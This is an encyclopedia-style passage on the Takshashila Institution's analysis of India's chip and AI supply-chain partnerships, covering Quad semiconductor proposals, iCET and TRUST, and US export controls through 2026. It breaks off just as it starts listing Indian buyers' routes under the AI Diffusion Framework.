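# The Takshashila Institution on India–US technology partnership, the Quad and chip supply-chain coalitions

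## The Takshashila Institution, the chip supply chain and the coalitions it studies

The Takshashila Institution is a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru, India. Since 2020 its researchers have argued that no country can by itself secure its supply of semiconductors, or of the artificial intelligence that runs on them, and that India should work through small groups of trusted partners. That advice was tested between 2021 and 2026, as India entered a series of technology arrangements with the United States and American allies while the US government repeatedly rewrote its rules on who may buy advanced chips. Arrangements like these, in which governments cooperate on strategically important technology with partners they have chosen, are called techno-alliances.

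### The institution and its writers

Takshashila grew out of a blog. A group of writers on Indian foreign affairs, who often used pseudonyms and had day jobs, started an online magazine in April 2007 and founded Takshashila in mid-2009, according to the institution's *Milestones*. Nitin Pai was one of seven co-founders. The institution calls itself independent, non-partisan and non-profit. It publishes research on subjects from defence to economic policy, and its main course is a 12-week certificate in public policy.

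The philanthropist Rohini Nilekani gave the Takshashila Institution an early grant in October 2009, and Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies still list it as a current grantee in *The Takshashila Institution*. Student fees do not cover the full cost of the courses, and the institution's *Pay It Forward* asks its roughly 10,000 alumni for yearly gifts. In that appeal, the institution says it does not tailor research to donors' preferences. Pai described a stricter rule in a July 2015 blog post, which Dave (2015) forwarded to a mailing list in *Five years of Takshashila*. The founders had decided to operate "solely on Indian money", partly because foreign grants would let opponents portray the institution's arguments as a foreign agenda. The current appeal contains no such pledge, so it is unclear whether the rule still holds.

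Most of the Takshashila Institution's work on chips and AI comes from its *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*, which studies the geopolitics of technology "from an Indian national interest perspective". The programme also covers strategic minerals and open-source technology. Its writers recommend cooperation with Washington when they think India would gain from it, and they judge American policy by the same measure. In one recent paper, they assess from India's point of view whether the US should sell advanced AI chips to China.

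Pranay Kotasthane, the institution's deputy director, chairs the programme. Before moving into policy, he worked as an engineer, designing circuits for mobile processors at two large companies, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane* page. Lawfare, which published a podcast interview with him, identifies the companies as Texas Instruments and Qualcomm. He and the chip engineer Abhiram Manchi wrote a book on semiconductor geopolitics, *When the Chips Are Down* (2023). Pai, who directs the institution, studied electrical engineering and worked on technology policy for the Singapore government before returning to India in 2012, according to Business Standard's *Nitin Pai* page. He supplied the metaphor of "bubbles of trust", small groups of strategic partners that trade technology freely and may later merge with others.

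Several analysts work alongside them. Bharath Reddy spent 12 years building software for 4G base stations, according to the Takshashila Institution's page *Bharath Reddy*, and now writes on AI supply chains. Arindam Goswami, a computer engineer who ran backend engineering at the streaming service SonyLIV, writes on export controls. Ashwin Prasad mainly covers space and military technology. Satya Sahu, a law graduate, researched semiconductors and AI governance and edited the programme's newsletter, but is no longer on the institution's staff list, *Team Takshashila*.

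Most of what the Takshashila Institution publishes is signed opinion. Its code of conduct, in *Takshashila Ombudsman*, requires staff to separate their own opinions from the institution's, and Pai wrote in 2015 that the institution had no official view that members had to follow. Among the exceptions is the page for its semiconductor project, *Siliconpolitik*, which uses an institutional "we" to state the belief that India should use its strength in chip design to occupy strategic points in the supply chain, instead of joining the rush to make everything at home.

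Kotasthane is also an alumnus of Quad Leaders Lead On-Demand, a US State Department programme named after the Quad, the grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. DNN24's *Pax Silica* (2026), reprinted from the US Embassy's magazine *SPAN*, describes him as an alumnus. In it, he explains an American-led coalition to Indian readers. Attending such a programme is weak evidence of influence, and he was making the case for Quad cooperation on chips by April 2021. Still, the embassy evidently finds his account of US policy useful, which is relevant to weighing his judgements of that policy.

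### How a chip is made

*Siliconpolitik* (Kotasthane, April 2021) divides chipmaking into three stages. Its market shares are from 2018 to 2021, so they describe the industry as it stood when Kotasthane first proposed a coalition around it.

The first stage is design, in which engineers produce the blueprint of a chip. It takes a great many skilled people and no factory. Companies that do only this, and pay others to make their chips, are called fabless, and American firms earned 62 per cent of the world's fabless revenue in 2018. Designers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software, a market that three suppliers dominate: Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics. All three operate from the United States, although the German group Siemens bought Mentor in 2017. Designers also license ready-made processor cores, above all from ARM, whose cores powered 90 per cent of the main processors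 in mobile phones. (Kotasthane counted ARM as an American asset because Nvidia had agreed to buy it in 2020. That sale collapsed in 2022.)

India contributes to the chip supply chain mainly through design. Texas Instruments set up there in 1985, and by 2019 eight of the largest chip companies had Indian design houses. Kotasthane says in the *SPAN* interview that India has about 20 per cent of the world's design engineers. Few of India's design engineers work on chips that an Indian company owns. Kotasthane blames a shortage of risk capital and the price of EDA licences, which together make it safer to sell design services to foreign firms than to develop a product.

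Chips are then made in factories called fabs. Machines coat a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, project the circuit pattern onto it, and use gases to etch away the unwanted material. They repeat these steps for many layers. Taiwan earned 73 per cent of the world's contract manufacturing revenue in 2018, but its fabs could not run without foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced patterns. Three of the five biggest equipment makers are American. Japanese companies met nearly 70 per cent of demand for etching gas, and two of them, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, made 57 per cent of all wafers.

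Chipmaking also depends on helium, which fabs use as a coolant and which comes mainly from the United States, Russia and Qatar. In March 2026, strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex cut world helium capacity by about 30 per cent, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (2026). Buyers cannot easily stockpile helium against such a shock because it leaks out of storage.

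Assembly, testing and packaging is the last stage, in which workers and machines check the finished chip and enclose it so that it can connect to the rest of a device. Firms that do this for other companies are called OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) companies. Labour costs matter more at this stage, which is why the work moved from the United States to East and Southeast Asia. Taiwan had 54 per cent of OSAT revenue in 2018. India had no large commercial fab in 2021, but it was already assembling phones for export, which Kotasthane saw as a base for moving into packaging.

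Few countries take part in each step, mostly because keeping up is so expensive. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona to make 5-nanometre chips from 2024, by which time, Kotasthane pointed out, 5 nanometres would no longer be the leading edge. A manufacturer that wants to stay there must spend again every few years. A handful of manufacturers in East Asia took on that expense, which allowed thousands of fabless companies elsewhere to operate without it. The arrangement made chips cheap and progress fast, but it also created chokepoints, steps that so few firms or countries control that they can cut everyone else off. Even Intel, which made most of its own chips, depended on some 16,000 suppliers.

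Kotasthane calls semiconductors "metacritical", meaning that progress in most other important technologies, including AI, depends on progress in chips. If he is right, a country that loses access to chips falls behind in those technologies too.

### Export controls

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. A country that controls a chokepoint in the supply chain can extend such rules to foreign companies. The United States was able to bar TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes its chips in Taiwan, from supplying the Chinese company Huawei because TSMC's fabs use American equipment.

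In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026) examines whether controls achieve their purpose, sorting past cases by how much of the supply chain the imposing countries control and how closely they cooperate.

| | Close cooperation among suppliers | Little cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **High control of the supply chain** | "Iron Gate": nuclear technology | "Fragile Bloc": supercomputers |
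| **Low control of the supply chain** | "Paper Wall": biotechnology | "Hollow Threat": encryption in the 1990s |

Cooperation matters because a single leak can be very expensive. The Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), by Goswami, describes nine machines that firms in Japan and Norway, both American allies, sold to the Soviet Union for $17 million during the Cold War. Soviet submarines became twenty times quieter, and the Pentagon put the cost of compensating for this at $30 billion.

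The grid sorts examples, with one case to a box and no measure of what counts as "high". Its strongest box is also less secure than the label suggests, since India built nuclear weapons despite the nuclear controls. Goswami himself expects today's American restrictions on China to speed up Chinese self-reliance and split the world's technology market into separate groups. Konark Bhandari of the think tank Carnegie India was more impressed by the restrictions' force in *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* (2023), where he observed that China's chip programme had mostly failed despite several multibillion-dollar rounds of investment. The two are partly answering different questions, since a control can hurt its target for years and still eventually produce a competitor.

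Bhandari's more useful point is that export controls don't offer third countries the gains that tariffs can. When the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods, countries such as Vietnam gained because factories moved there. Export controls instead remove access to things that usually have no substitute. The American controls of October 2022 targeted China. Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls that named no target but gave officials discretion over sales to any destination, so Indian buyers would probably need licences too. In July 2023, China imposed licensing on gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chips. All of these measures affected what India could buy, although it was not a party to the disputes.

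Some parts of the AI economy lack such convenient chokepoints. Abhivardhan (2026) distinguishes the contest over semiconductors, which centres on chokepoints and denial, from AI ecosystems, where data and cloud services still flow much more freely between rivals.

### Strategic autonomy

Strategic autonomy is India's aim of making its own decisions without depending on any one power. In technology, the history behind this aim goes back to 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States. The suppliers had intended both the reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. India returned to civilian nuclear commerce only through its 2008 agreement with the United States.

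One can draw opposite lessons from this. A country that has been cut off once has reason to build its own technology and to distrust any supplier whose government licenses exports. But an agreement with Washington ended the exclusion, and self-reliance is harder in chips than in reactors because the supply chain is so long. Indian engineers design chips with American software, often in the offices of American companies. A partnership might make that access more predictable, but it would also deepen India's dependence on America. A coalition that protects its members from China's chokepoints does not by itself protect them from the ones America holds.

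Takshashila's writers lean towards partnership but differ in emphasis. Lokendra Sharma and Prasad, in *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, take past denial as a reason for more collaboration. They want India to use foreign partners to develop foundational strengths "while it still can". Goswami gives more weight to domestic research and a spread of suppliers, and thinks India can turn denial into a long-term advantage. Saurabh Todi, in a collection by Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Assessing the Global and Local Landscape of 'Critical Technologies'*, would let policy vary with the maturity of each technology and with India's relationship to the country that leads in it. The right amount of dependence on America would therefore change with India's relations with America.

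### The arrangements in order

Governments use the label "critical and emerging technologies" for those they consider important to national security or economic strength. An American list of October 2020 had 20 entries. Shambhavi Naik objects, in the collection by Naik and colleagues, that such lists rarely make clear what a country lacks or what its government should do about it. The label has nonetheless moved technology into the hands of security officials. Kotasthane (2023), in *High-Technology Geopolitics in the Post-Pandemic World*, found it unusual that India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, led the Indian delegation at the first iCET meeting, where the talk was of "innovation bridges". Four arrangements matter most for what follows:

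- March 2021: the Quad's leaders announce a working group on critical and emerging technologies.
- May 2022: India and the United States announce iCET, the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, which they launch in January 2023.
- February 2025: TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) replaces iCET.
- December 2025: the United States launches Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to models, which India joins in February 2026.

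## 2020–2023: the case for a Quad semiconductor partnership

In December 2020, before the Quad's leaders had held a summit, Kotasthane and his colleague Rohan Seth argued in the *Hindustan Times* that the group's next step should be a dialogue on high technology. That October, according to Rajagopalan (2024), the trade ministers of three Quad members, Australia, India and Japan, had decided to set up a supply chain initiative to counter China's control over certain essential goods. In the two and a half years after the article, Takshashila's writers developed the suggestion of a dialogue into a detailed programme centred on semiconductors.

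### Bubbles of trust

The programme is based on an idea Pai had published a month earlier in *India should create bubbles of trust with its geopolitical allies*, a column for the newspaper *Mint*. During the pandemic, pairs of countries had agreed on "air bubbles" that let people fly between them while most borders stayed closed. Pai wanted India to do something similar with technology, building trust with one strategic partner at a time and then exploring whether the pairs could merge into larger groups. He named the United States, Japan, Taiwan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea as candidates.

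Pai later applied the idea to the Quad in *A Middle Path to Economic Cooperation*, an essay for the Sydney Dialogue, a technology policy conference. He presented bubbles as a compromise between technological self-reliance and unrestricted globalisation, and suggested that the Quad's new technology working group draft a framework for the leaders to adopt at their next summit. The framework would cover only the information industries, from chips and networks to software platforms and content, so the four governments could avoid the long negotiations of a trade agreement. Pai did not propose replacing China as a supplier; each Quad country imported more from China than from its three partners combined.

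This limit probably would not have made the framework quick to negotiate. Pai himself says democracies disagree about privacy, data and competition between platforms, all of which fall within the information industries. One of his conditions for a bubble, confidence in each other's courts, also takes years to build. Kotasthane's version was narrower because it began with chips alone.

### Why chips came first

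Kotasthane published his working paper in April 2021, six weeks after the Quad's first leaders' summit. The leaders had announced the working group without naming the technologies it would cover, and its tasks ranged from technical standards to telecommunications equipment. Kotasthane asked it to concentrate on chips. He expected success there to give the four governments the confidence to take on harder subjects.

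Kotasthane chose chips because he considered them metacritical, meaning that other important technologies depend on them. AI needs specialised processors that move data to and from memory faster. Self-driving cars need better processors and sensors, and 5G networks need new signal-processing chips and power amplifiers. Older industries depend on chips too. Kotasthane cites a forecast that carmakers would lose $60.6 billion in revenue because of the 2021 chip shortage.

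This is a good reason to make chips a high priority, but it does not apply only to chips. Chips depend on minerals and purified gases, much as AI depends on chips. By the same reasoning, the Quad could have started with minerals, for which it later announced its largest sums.

Kotasthane gave two reasons why a country cannot solve the problem by making its own chips. First, fabs need new investment every few years, so a government would have to keep funding them to keep up. Second, fabs are only one stage of the supply chain, and a self-sufficient country would also need leading researchers, cheap packaging and companies that build devices around the chips. Even the United States had struggled to bring back the manufacture of circuit boards and memory chips. Kotasthane accepted that subsidies might fill some gaps and create a few national champions.

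He therefore replaced self-sufficiency with two goals. The primary goal is to have enough redundancy in the global supply chain that no adversary can dominate it. The secondary goal is to have enough expertise at every stage to outpace China, which he identifies as the adversary, and to restrict its access to technology if relations worsen.

These goals would affect India differently. Redundancy could bring it factories and a safer supply of chips. Restricting China would mean enforcing export controls, which other countries had long used against India, and accepting the risk of retaliation. Kotasthane's paper contains little about these downsides.

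### What each country would bring

Kotasthane justified the choice of the Quad by comparing its members, with figures from 2018 to 2021.

| | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Six of the ten largest fabless companies (2019–20); 51 per cent of the revenue of companies that both design and make chips (2018) | Manufacturing in decline since the 1980s; labour too expensive for packaging |
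| **Japan** | Leading makers of photoresist, etching gas and wafers | 1 per cent of fabless revenue (2018); packaging too expensive |
| **Australia** | Deposits of silica, gallium and indium; the world's largest lithium producer | No large chip company at any stage; little risk capital; few specialists |
| **India** | Design centres that can handle a chip from start to finish; growing phone assembly | Few products of its own; no large commercial fab |

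(Kotasthane also called Australia the leading supplier of neodymium, a metal used in strong magnets. China leads that market.)

The strengths fit together well. Indian engineers could design a chip with American software, and a fab could make it with Japanese chemicals. But Kotasthane concedes that the four countries lacked leading-edge manufacturing. Taiwan had 73 per cent of contract manufacturing revenue, so companies from the Quad had at most 27 per cent, and they competed with South Korean and Chinese companies for that. Kotasthane's comparison shows that the four countries had different strengths, but it doesn't answer his original question of whether their combined strength was enough to reach his two goals.

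He proposed addressing the gap by widening the group later. Once the Quad had made a start, it could form a manufacturing bubble with Taiwan and South Korea, and another with Taiwan and the European Union for research and design standards. Israel, Singapore and Vietnam might follow. He did not want the Quad to become an exclusive industrial bloc.

### The proposals

Kotasthane grouped his recommendations under three principles, the first of which was to focus on securing the whole supply chain instead of trying to manufacture everything at home. American subsidies targeted the most advanced chips, those of 5 nanometres and below, where a smaller number means a newer generation of manufacturing. But electric vehicles and 5G radios would still need chips of 28 nanometres and above. Kotasthane proposed a consortium that would pool the four countries' money and build fabs for different generations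 across all of them. Those fabs could give priority to fabless companies from the Quad.

On the same principle, Kotasthane favoured common standards. Every processor follows an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out. The two dominant sets, Intel's x86 and ARM's, carry licence fees that deter universities and small companies. RISC-V is an open alternative that anyone can use for free, and he wanted Quad research centres to develop it. He also wanted joint work on making chips from gallium nitride, a compound that can outperform silicon in some uses.

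He expected shared standards to give the Quad's companies a lasting advantage. RISC-V seems unlikely to provide one, because it is an open standard that Chinese companies can use as freely as Indian ones. Work on RISC-V would reduce costs for Indian designers but do much less to help the Quad outpace China.

The second principle was to merge bubbles carefully, starting small. The third was that governments should do what companies can't or won't. He reasoned that companies already know where it is cheapest to make things, but only governments can speed up visas for engineers, lift limits on technology transfer or align export controls. He suggested that the four patent offices speed up each other's applications, and that the governments create a joint fund to make EDA software cheaper for the Quad's designers. He also wanted them to bring their contract and trade secret rules closer together,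 since companies would not form partnerships in countries whose courts they distrusted.

Most of these measures required more of the United States than of the other three Quad members, because American companies owned much of the technology and the US government imposed many of the restrictions. Kotasthane presented the EDA fund as a way to spread fabless design beyond the United States, which means helping foreign rivals of American companies. The main reason he gave for the United States to agree was a shared interest in staying ahead of China.

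### Obstacles and replies

One of the three obstacles Kotasthane foresaw was that each country might pursue self-sufficiency and compete with the others. He thought the United States would be most tempted to do so because it was already strong in design and equipment, though he argued that even it could not bring every stage home. But a government can want fabs and the jobs that come with them on its own soil without believing in complete self-sufficiency. India approved a national chip subsidy programme of about $10 billion in December 2021, and the US Congress provided about $52 billion for its own national programme in August 2022.

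In an October 2021 interview with Scroll.in, Kotasthane described India's policy of self-reliance, Atmanirbhar Bharat, as a greater danger than any quarrel between India and the United States over technology. He argued that India would raise import duties if it took the policy to mean replacing imports. Taiwanese investors had reportedly already complained about those duties, because a fab in India has to import all its equipment. He preferred the word *atmashakti*, or one's own strength, and did not mind if that strength came from American companies investing in India. He recommended starting with modest fabs, such as 65-nanometre ones. Asked whether the Indian state had the capacity to manage such a partnership, he answered "I don't think we do", but hoped that India could build that capacity.

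Another obstacle was that the four Quad countries might insist on waiting for Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union. Scroll.in asked more pointedly why India was a better partner for Washington than South Korea, a treaty ally. Kotasthane replied that the Quad was the only group ready to spend money and take on China, while the Europeans were "still thinking internally".

Later events count against that reply. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export controls after the American ones of October 2022, and both countries mattered because their companies made the chipmaking machines. The Netherlands is a member of the European Union, and Washington did not need India or Australia for these controls.

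The last obstacle was the breadth of the agenda. Disputes over data protection or digital competition would hold up everything else, so he wanted to begin with chips.

Kotasthane also underestimated China's ability to retaliate. He told Scroll.in that in chips China probably controlled no important lever that could stop the four countries together. In July 2023 China announced licensing rules for gallium and germanium exports, which took effect that August. Gallium is the raw material for gallium nitride, one of the two technologies he had wanted the Quad to develop. The licences did not stop chipmaking in the Quad countries, so his prediction may still hold in the strict sense.

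### The Quad takes up chips

On 24 September 2021, at their first in-person summit, the Quad's leaders announced a Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative to "map capacity, identify vulnerabilities, and bolster supply-chain security" for chips and their components. The working group had also chosen five priority fields: semiconductors, biotechnology, space, 5G and cybersecurity. Kotasthane welcomed both decisions in *The Quad Makes the First Siliconpolitik Move* (October 2021). In an April paper, he had asked the group to set priorities, though nothing indicates that the paper led it to do so.

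He also thought the initiative showed a change of mindset, from national self-sufficiency to cooperation. A promise to map the supply chain is weak evidence of that. Governments can study a supply chain together while competing for its fabs, and the following year's subsidies suggest that they were doing so.

Kotasthane later proposed that the consortium manage a jointly held Quad Supply Chain Resilience Fund. The group would build plants in India, Japan or Australia for analog and memory chips of 45 nanometres and above, while the United States worked on the most advanced fabs.

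He argued that the partnership would succeed only if the United States, which had long restricted transfers of chip technology, began to treat Quad members as partners in that field. He wanted it to reduce export controls, screen investment from like-minded countries less strictly, fund ambitious joint research and admit partners to its programme of trusted chipmakers. He took these measures from Stephen Ezell, with whom he later wrote an article on the subject. His precedent was AUKUS, the September 2021 defence arrangement under which the United States agreed to share sensitive technology with Australia and the United Kingdom.

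The precedent was weaker for India than for the rest of the Quad. Australia and Japan, like the United Kingdom, are treaty allies of the United States, but India is not. Kotasthane told Scroll.in that the word "allied" was "a no-go in foreign policy circles".

The Takshashila Institution's *The Quad Agenda for Semiconductors, Biotechnology, and Space*, a brief for the period after the May 2023 Hiroshima summit, repeated the institution's chip proposals and added biotechnology and space. In biotechnology, it recommended a manufacturing hub in India, backed by all four countries, to improve laboratories and factories, train workers and make funding easier to find. In space, it recommended exploring a Quad space station, with Japan as India's equal partner and Australia as a junior one. The institution saw less scope for working with the US government, whose priorities in space differed, than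 with American companies.

The institution took the new fields from the Quad working group's list of five, but adding them widened the agenda, which Kotasthane had warned against two years earlier. The brief's reading list includes Manoj Kewalramani's article *Quad Needs a More Near-Term, Outcomes-Focussed Approach*, but a space station was a long-term project and unlikely to make the supply of chips safer.

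### The record up to December 2026

The Quad came closest to Kotasthane's programme at its leaders' summit in Wilmington, Delaware, in September 2024. The leaders welcomed a memorandum of cooperation on a Semiconductor Supply Chains Contingency Network, intended to help the four countries deal with disruptions together. They also launched BioExplore, a small research project that uses AI to study living organisms. Neither involved building anything on the scale Takshashila had proposed. The Quad appears to have adopted none of the larger ideas, which were a consortium for fabs, a joint chip fund, shared EDA licences, a biotechnology hub and a space station.

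On 31 October 2026, the Quad's four foreign ministers met in Atlanta and promised to map the chokepoints in the supply chains for chips and AI hardware, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026). Their leaders had promised much the same for chips in 2021. The governments may have completed that first map and kept it confidential, and may now need a newer one that includes AI hardware. If not, the mapping, which was the most modest part of the 2021 initiative, was still unfinished.

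The Quad's larger commitments are now in other fields. In May 2026 the ministers announced a Critical Minerals Framework, through which they intend to mobilise up to $20 billion, including private money and existing projects, according to South Asian Herald's *Quad Unveils Critical Minerals Framework, Expands Cooperation Across the Indo-Pacific* (2026). EconoTimes noted that in Atlanta they added more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific, but gave no list of projects or timetable. China's export restrictions help explain the turn to minerals. Shalal (2026), in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, reported that Japan had been extremely critical of Beijing's limits on mineral exports, although the ministers' joint statement did not name China.

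ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, written after the May meeting, is more favorable. Critics had for years faulted the group for holding many high-level meetings and achieving little, but ORF America saw it working harder on fewer subjects, such as critical minerals, humanitarian assistance, maritime security and undersea cables. Kotasthane had argued for this kind of concentration. The governments adopted the approach but applied it mostly to subjects other than chips, perhaps because work on minerals and cables doesn't threaten any member's plans for its own fabs.

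The Quad leaders met less often than the Takshashila Institution had expected. In its May 2023 brief, Takshashila wrote that India would host the next summit in 2024. President Biden hosted it in Wilmington instead, and the leaders then expected to meet in India in 2025. IANS's *Quad leaders set for Manila meeting today* (2026) describes their meeting of 17 November 2026 in the Philippines, held while they were there for other Asian summits, as the first of President Trump's current term. As of December 2026, India had still not hosted the leaders' summit.

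The four governments kept working together in the meantime. Their foreign ministers met three times in 2026, in New Delhi, Manila and Atlanta, according to The New Indian Express' *'Delivering results for people in Indo-Pacific'* (2026). In Manila the leaders announced a forum for business executives, which India will host in Mumbai in early 2027. But the statement they issued there, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), mentions neither semiconductors nor the working group from which Kotasthane had hoped for so much.

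In January 2026, Takshashila's *India Must Architect Sectoral Plurilateral Blocs to Overcome Geopolitical Coercion* repeated that a bubble "must start small and mature before it expands". The Quad's cooperation on chips had started small but had hardly matured by then. A month later, India joined Pax Silica, a separate American-led coalition.

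## 2023–2026: iCET, TRUST and American controls on AI chips

The Quad's work on chips produced little beyond promises to map the supply chain. India and the United States made more progress on many of the same aims bilaterally, as companies announced plants and officials eased some rules. But India had little control over American policy. In January 2025 Washington announced limits on India's purchases of AI chips, and four months later it withdrew them.

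### How iCET worked

The two countries' national security councils ran iCET, with support from India's foreign ministry and the US State Department. It was a framework, not a treaty, so officials could add subjects. They began with semiconductors, quantum computing and telecommunications, and later added AI, defence, space, biotechnology, critical minerals and clean energy. After the main rounds of talks, in January 2023 and June 2024, the governments published fact sheets listing what they had agreed.

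In *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, a study for Carnegie India, Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024) thought this design helped because the security councils could push slower departments to act. They also warned that an arrangement with so little formal structure depends on a few committed officials and may lose momentum when those officials leave.

Indian officials hoped above all that it would bring exemptions from American export rules, while some in Washington asked how India could help the United States beat China.

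### Why security advisers discussed hackathons

Kotasthane opened his February 2023 paper with the first iCET meeting, where security officials discussed hackathons, pitch sessions, exchanges of engineers, and joint ventures in India to package chips and make older generations of them. They did so, he argued, because governments had come to see technologies once shaped by companies and universities as sources of national power. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "foundational" and said that the United States would try to widen its lead over China in them. The US chip controls followed in October.

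Kotasthane expected four trends over the next decade:

- Trade wars would at their core be technology wars. Nuclear weapons discourage large conventional wars and globalisation makes a full economic split too costly, but no one understood the equivalent limits in technology.
- Rivalry would speed up some breakthroughs, because governments that feel threatened spend more on innovation, as the United States did after the Soviet satellite Sputnik.
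- Technology companies would move closer to their own governments. Intel had wanted to build a fab in Chengdu, but dropped its plans for new Chinese fabs after Congress approved chip subsidies, although making chips in America cost more.
- Countries would share technology selectively, with partners whose strengths complemented their own. His examples were AUKUS and the jet engines discussed under iCET.

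The third forecast has been the least accurate. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, built a weaker chip, the H20, to keep selling to China within American limits. When the Trump administration banned that chip too, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, successfully lobbied for a reversal, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026).

Kotasthane thought Indian engineers could find jobs in countries short of engineers, and that India had a better chance than ever of receiving critical Western technology. He also thought India and Europe could promote open technology to gain more autonomy.

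*For India-US Partnership on New Tech, China Is One of Many Challenges*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Quint by another Takshashila analyst, argued that iCET would succeed only if researchers could move easily between the two countries' laboratories. It noted that far more Indians study in America than Americans in India, and recommended academic fellowships. It also recommended funding projects with a definite result, such as better farm output. It treated China as a reason to protect supply chains, but as only one of several concerns.

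### What iCET delivered

Modi's state visit to Washington in June 2023 produced the longest list of promises. Four Takshashila analysts, including Kotasthane, discussed the promises on semiconductors, telecommunications and space in *High-tech Developments between U.S. & India*, an episode of the podcast All Things Policy. Chaudhuri and Bhandari later used the same list to judge iCET and concluded that it was delivering. They had convened some of the iCET meetings themselves and judged it against the governments' own documents, so their assessment is friendly. They admit that several of the biggest deals had begun before iCET and that no one can tell what would have happened without it.

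The chip assembly and testing plant that the American company Micron is building in Gujarat shows the difficulty. Micron promised up to $825 million of the plant's $2.75 billion cost, and Indian governments promised the rest. India settled the company's tax treatment in under six months, though comparable agreements can take six years. Yet Chaudhuri and Bhandari say the investment was not a direct result of iCET. Beijing had declared Micron's products a security risk in May 2023, which gave the company its own reason to look beyond China.

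Chaudhuri and Bhandari predicted that India would attract eight to ten chip assembly and packaging units by 2026. In April 2026 the Takshashila Institution counted eight under construction, along with one commercial fab.

In defence, India signed a contract for 31 American drones in October 2024, at least eight years after the idea first came up. A plan for General Electric to make F414 jet engines with India's state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics was still under negotiation that month. Indian newspapers had reported that the Americans would transfer 80 per cent of the technology, up from 58 per cent in an offer a decade earlier. *Growing India-U.S. Relationship from Strength to Strength*, in the newsletter Takshashila Dispatch, predicted that the transfer would leave out the critical materials used in turbine blades. If the missing fifth contains the hardest part, the 80 per cent figure greatly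 overstates the transfer's value. The newsletter also pointed out that the engine was over 30 years old.

Export controls were the Indian side's main concern. Indian companies wanted a blanket waiver from US arms export rules, but US officials told Chaudhuri and Bhandari there was no chance of one. In May 2024 the US announced such an exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, but the AUKUS precedent Kotasthane had cited did not extend to India.

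India instead got help with applying for licences. The two governments opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue in June 2023, and American licensing officials held workshops for Indian companies, some of which then obtained licences in three or four months, where a year had been normal. This help probably mattered, because many Indian firms apparently either did not know what they could already buy or found applying too burdensome. Since 2018 India has had an American licence exception that Washington otherwise gives mainly to allies, but Indian buyers used it for only about $7.7 million of goods in 2022, compared with $1.3 billion for other countries.

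AI was one of the weakest parts of iCET. Chaudhuri and Bhandari had seen little activity beyond meetings between officials and outside experts. They also reported that Indian insiders, having watched American officials consider controls on advanced AI models for China and Russia, were worried and asked, "Could this happen to us?" Less than three months later, a new rule controlled both chips and models, and it applied to India.

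### From iCET to TRUST

President Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST on 13 February 2025, less than a month after Trump returned to office. The arrangement outlasted the officials who had built it, and the national security advisers continued to lead it. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, in *US - India TRUST Initiative*, describes TRUST as keeping iCET's focus on semiconductors, AI and quantum computing and expanding into minerals, biotechnology, energy and space. iCET had already covered most of these added fields, with projects in space and biotechnology and with minerals and clean energy among its priorities. The Wire's *What Key Issues Are Dropped From India-US Joint Statement* called the change an apparent rebranding.

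TRUST's main addition was a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India, which would tackle shortages of finance, electricity and network connections. TRUST also aims to reduce dependence on China for drug ingredients. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser expected milestones on the roadmap by the end of 2025 but does not name any that the governments reached. The two governments signed a joint statement on AI in February 2026, when India joined Pax Silica.

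A clearer result came in September 2026, when the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, launched the TRUST Fellowship. IANS's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026) describes year-long research projects at three Indian institutions for American postdoctoral researchers and young faculty members. Fellows receive $1,650 a month plus meals and campus housing, according to *U.S.-India TRUST Fellowship*, a page from IISc, one of the hosts. The scheme is close to what Takshashila's analyst had recommended in *The Quint*, although its founding sponsors are Indian philanthropies and it is small compared with the AI roadmap.

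Takshashila's writers appear to have published very little on TRUST. The programme's newsletter, Technopolitik, published a special issue on the Biden–Modi fact sheet of September 2024 and another, in August 2025, on the effect of American tariffs on technology trade with India, but apparently none on the launch of TRUST. The team wrote far more about chip controls.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

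The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) called it one of that administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policy. Earlier controls had mainly targeted China and other rivals, but the framework covered the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced AI chips freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could not buy them. India was in the large middle tier, whose members could buy chips within limits.

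The limits were less simple than many headlines suggested, as Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, explained for Takshashila. (Rao also writes as Ashwin Prasad.) The framework measured computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a chip twice as powerful used up twice as much of a quota. Indian buyers had three main routes:

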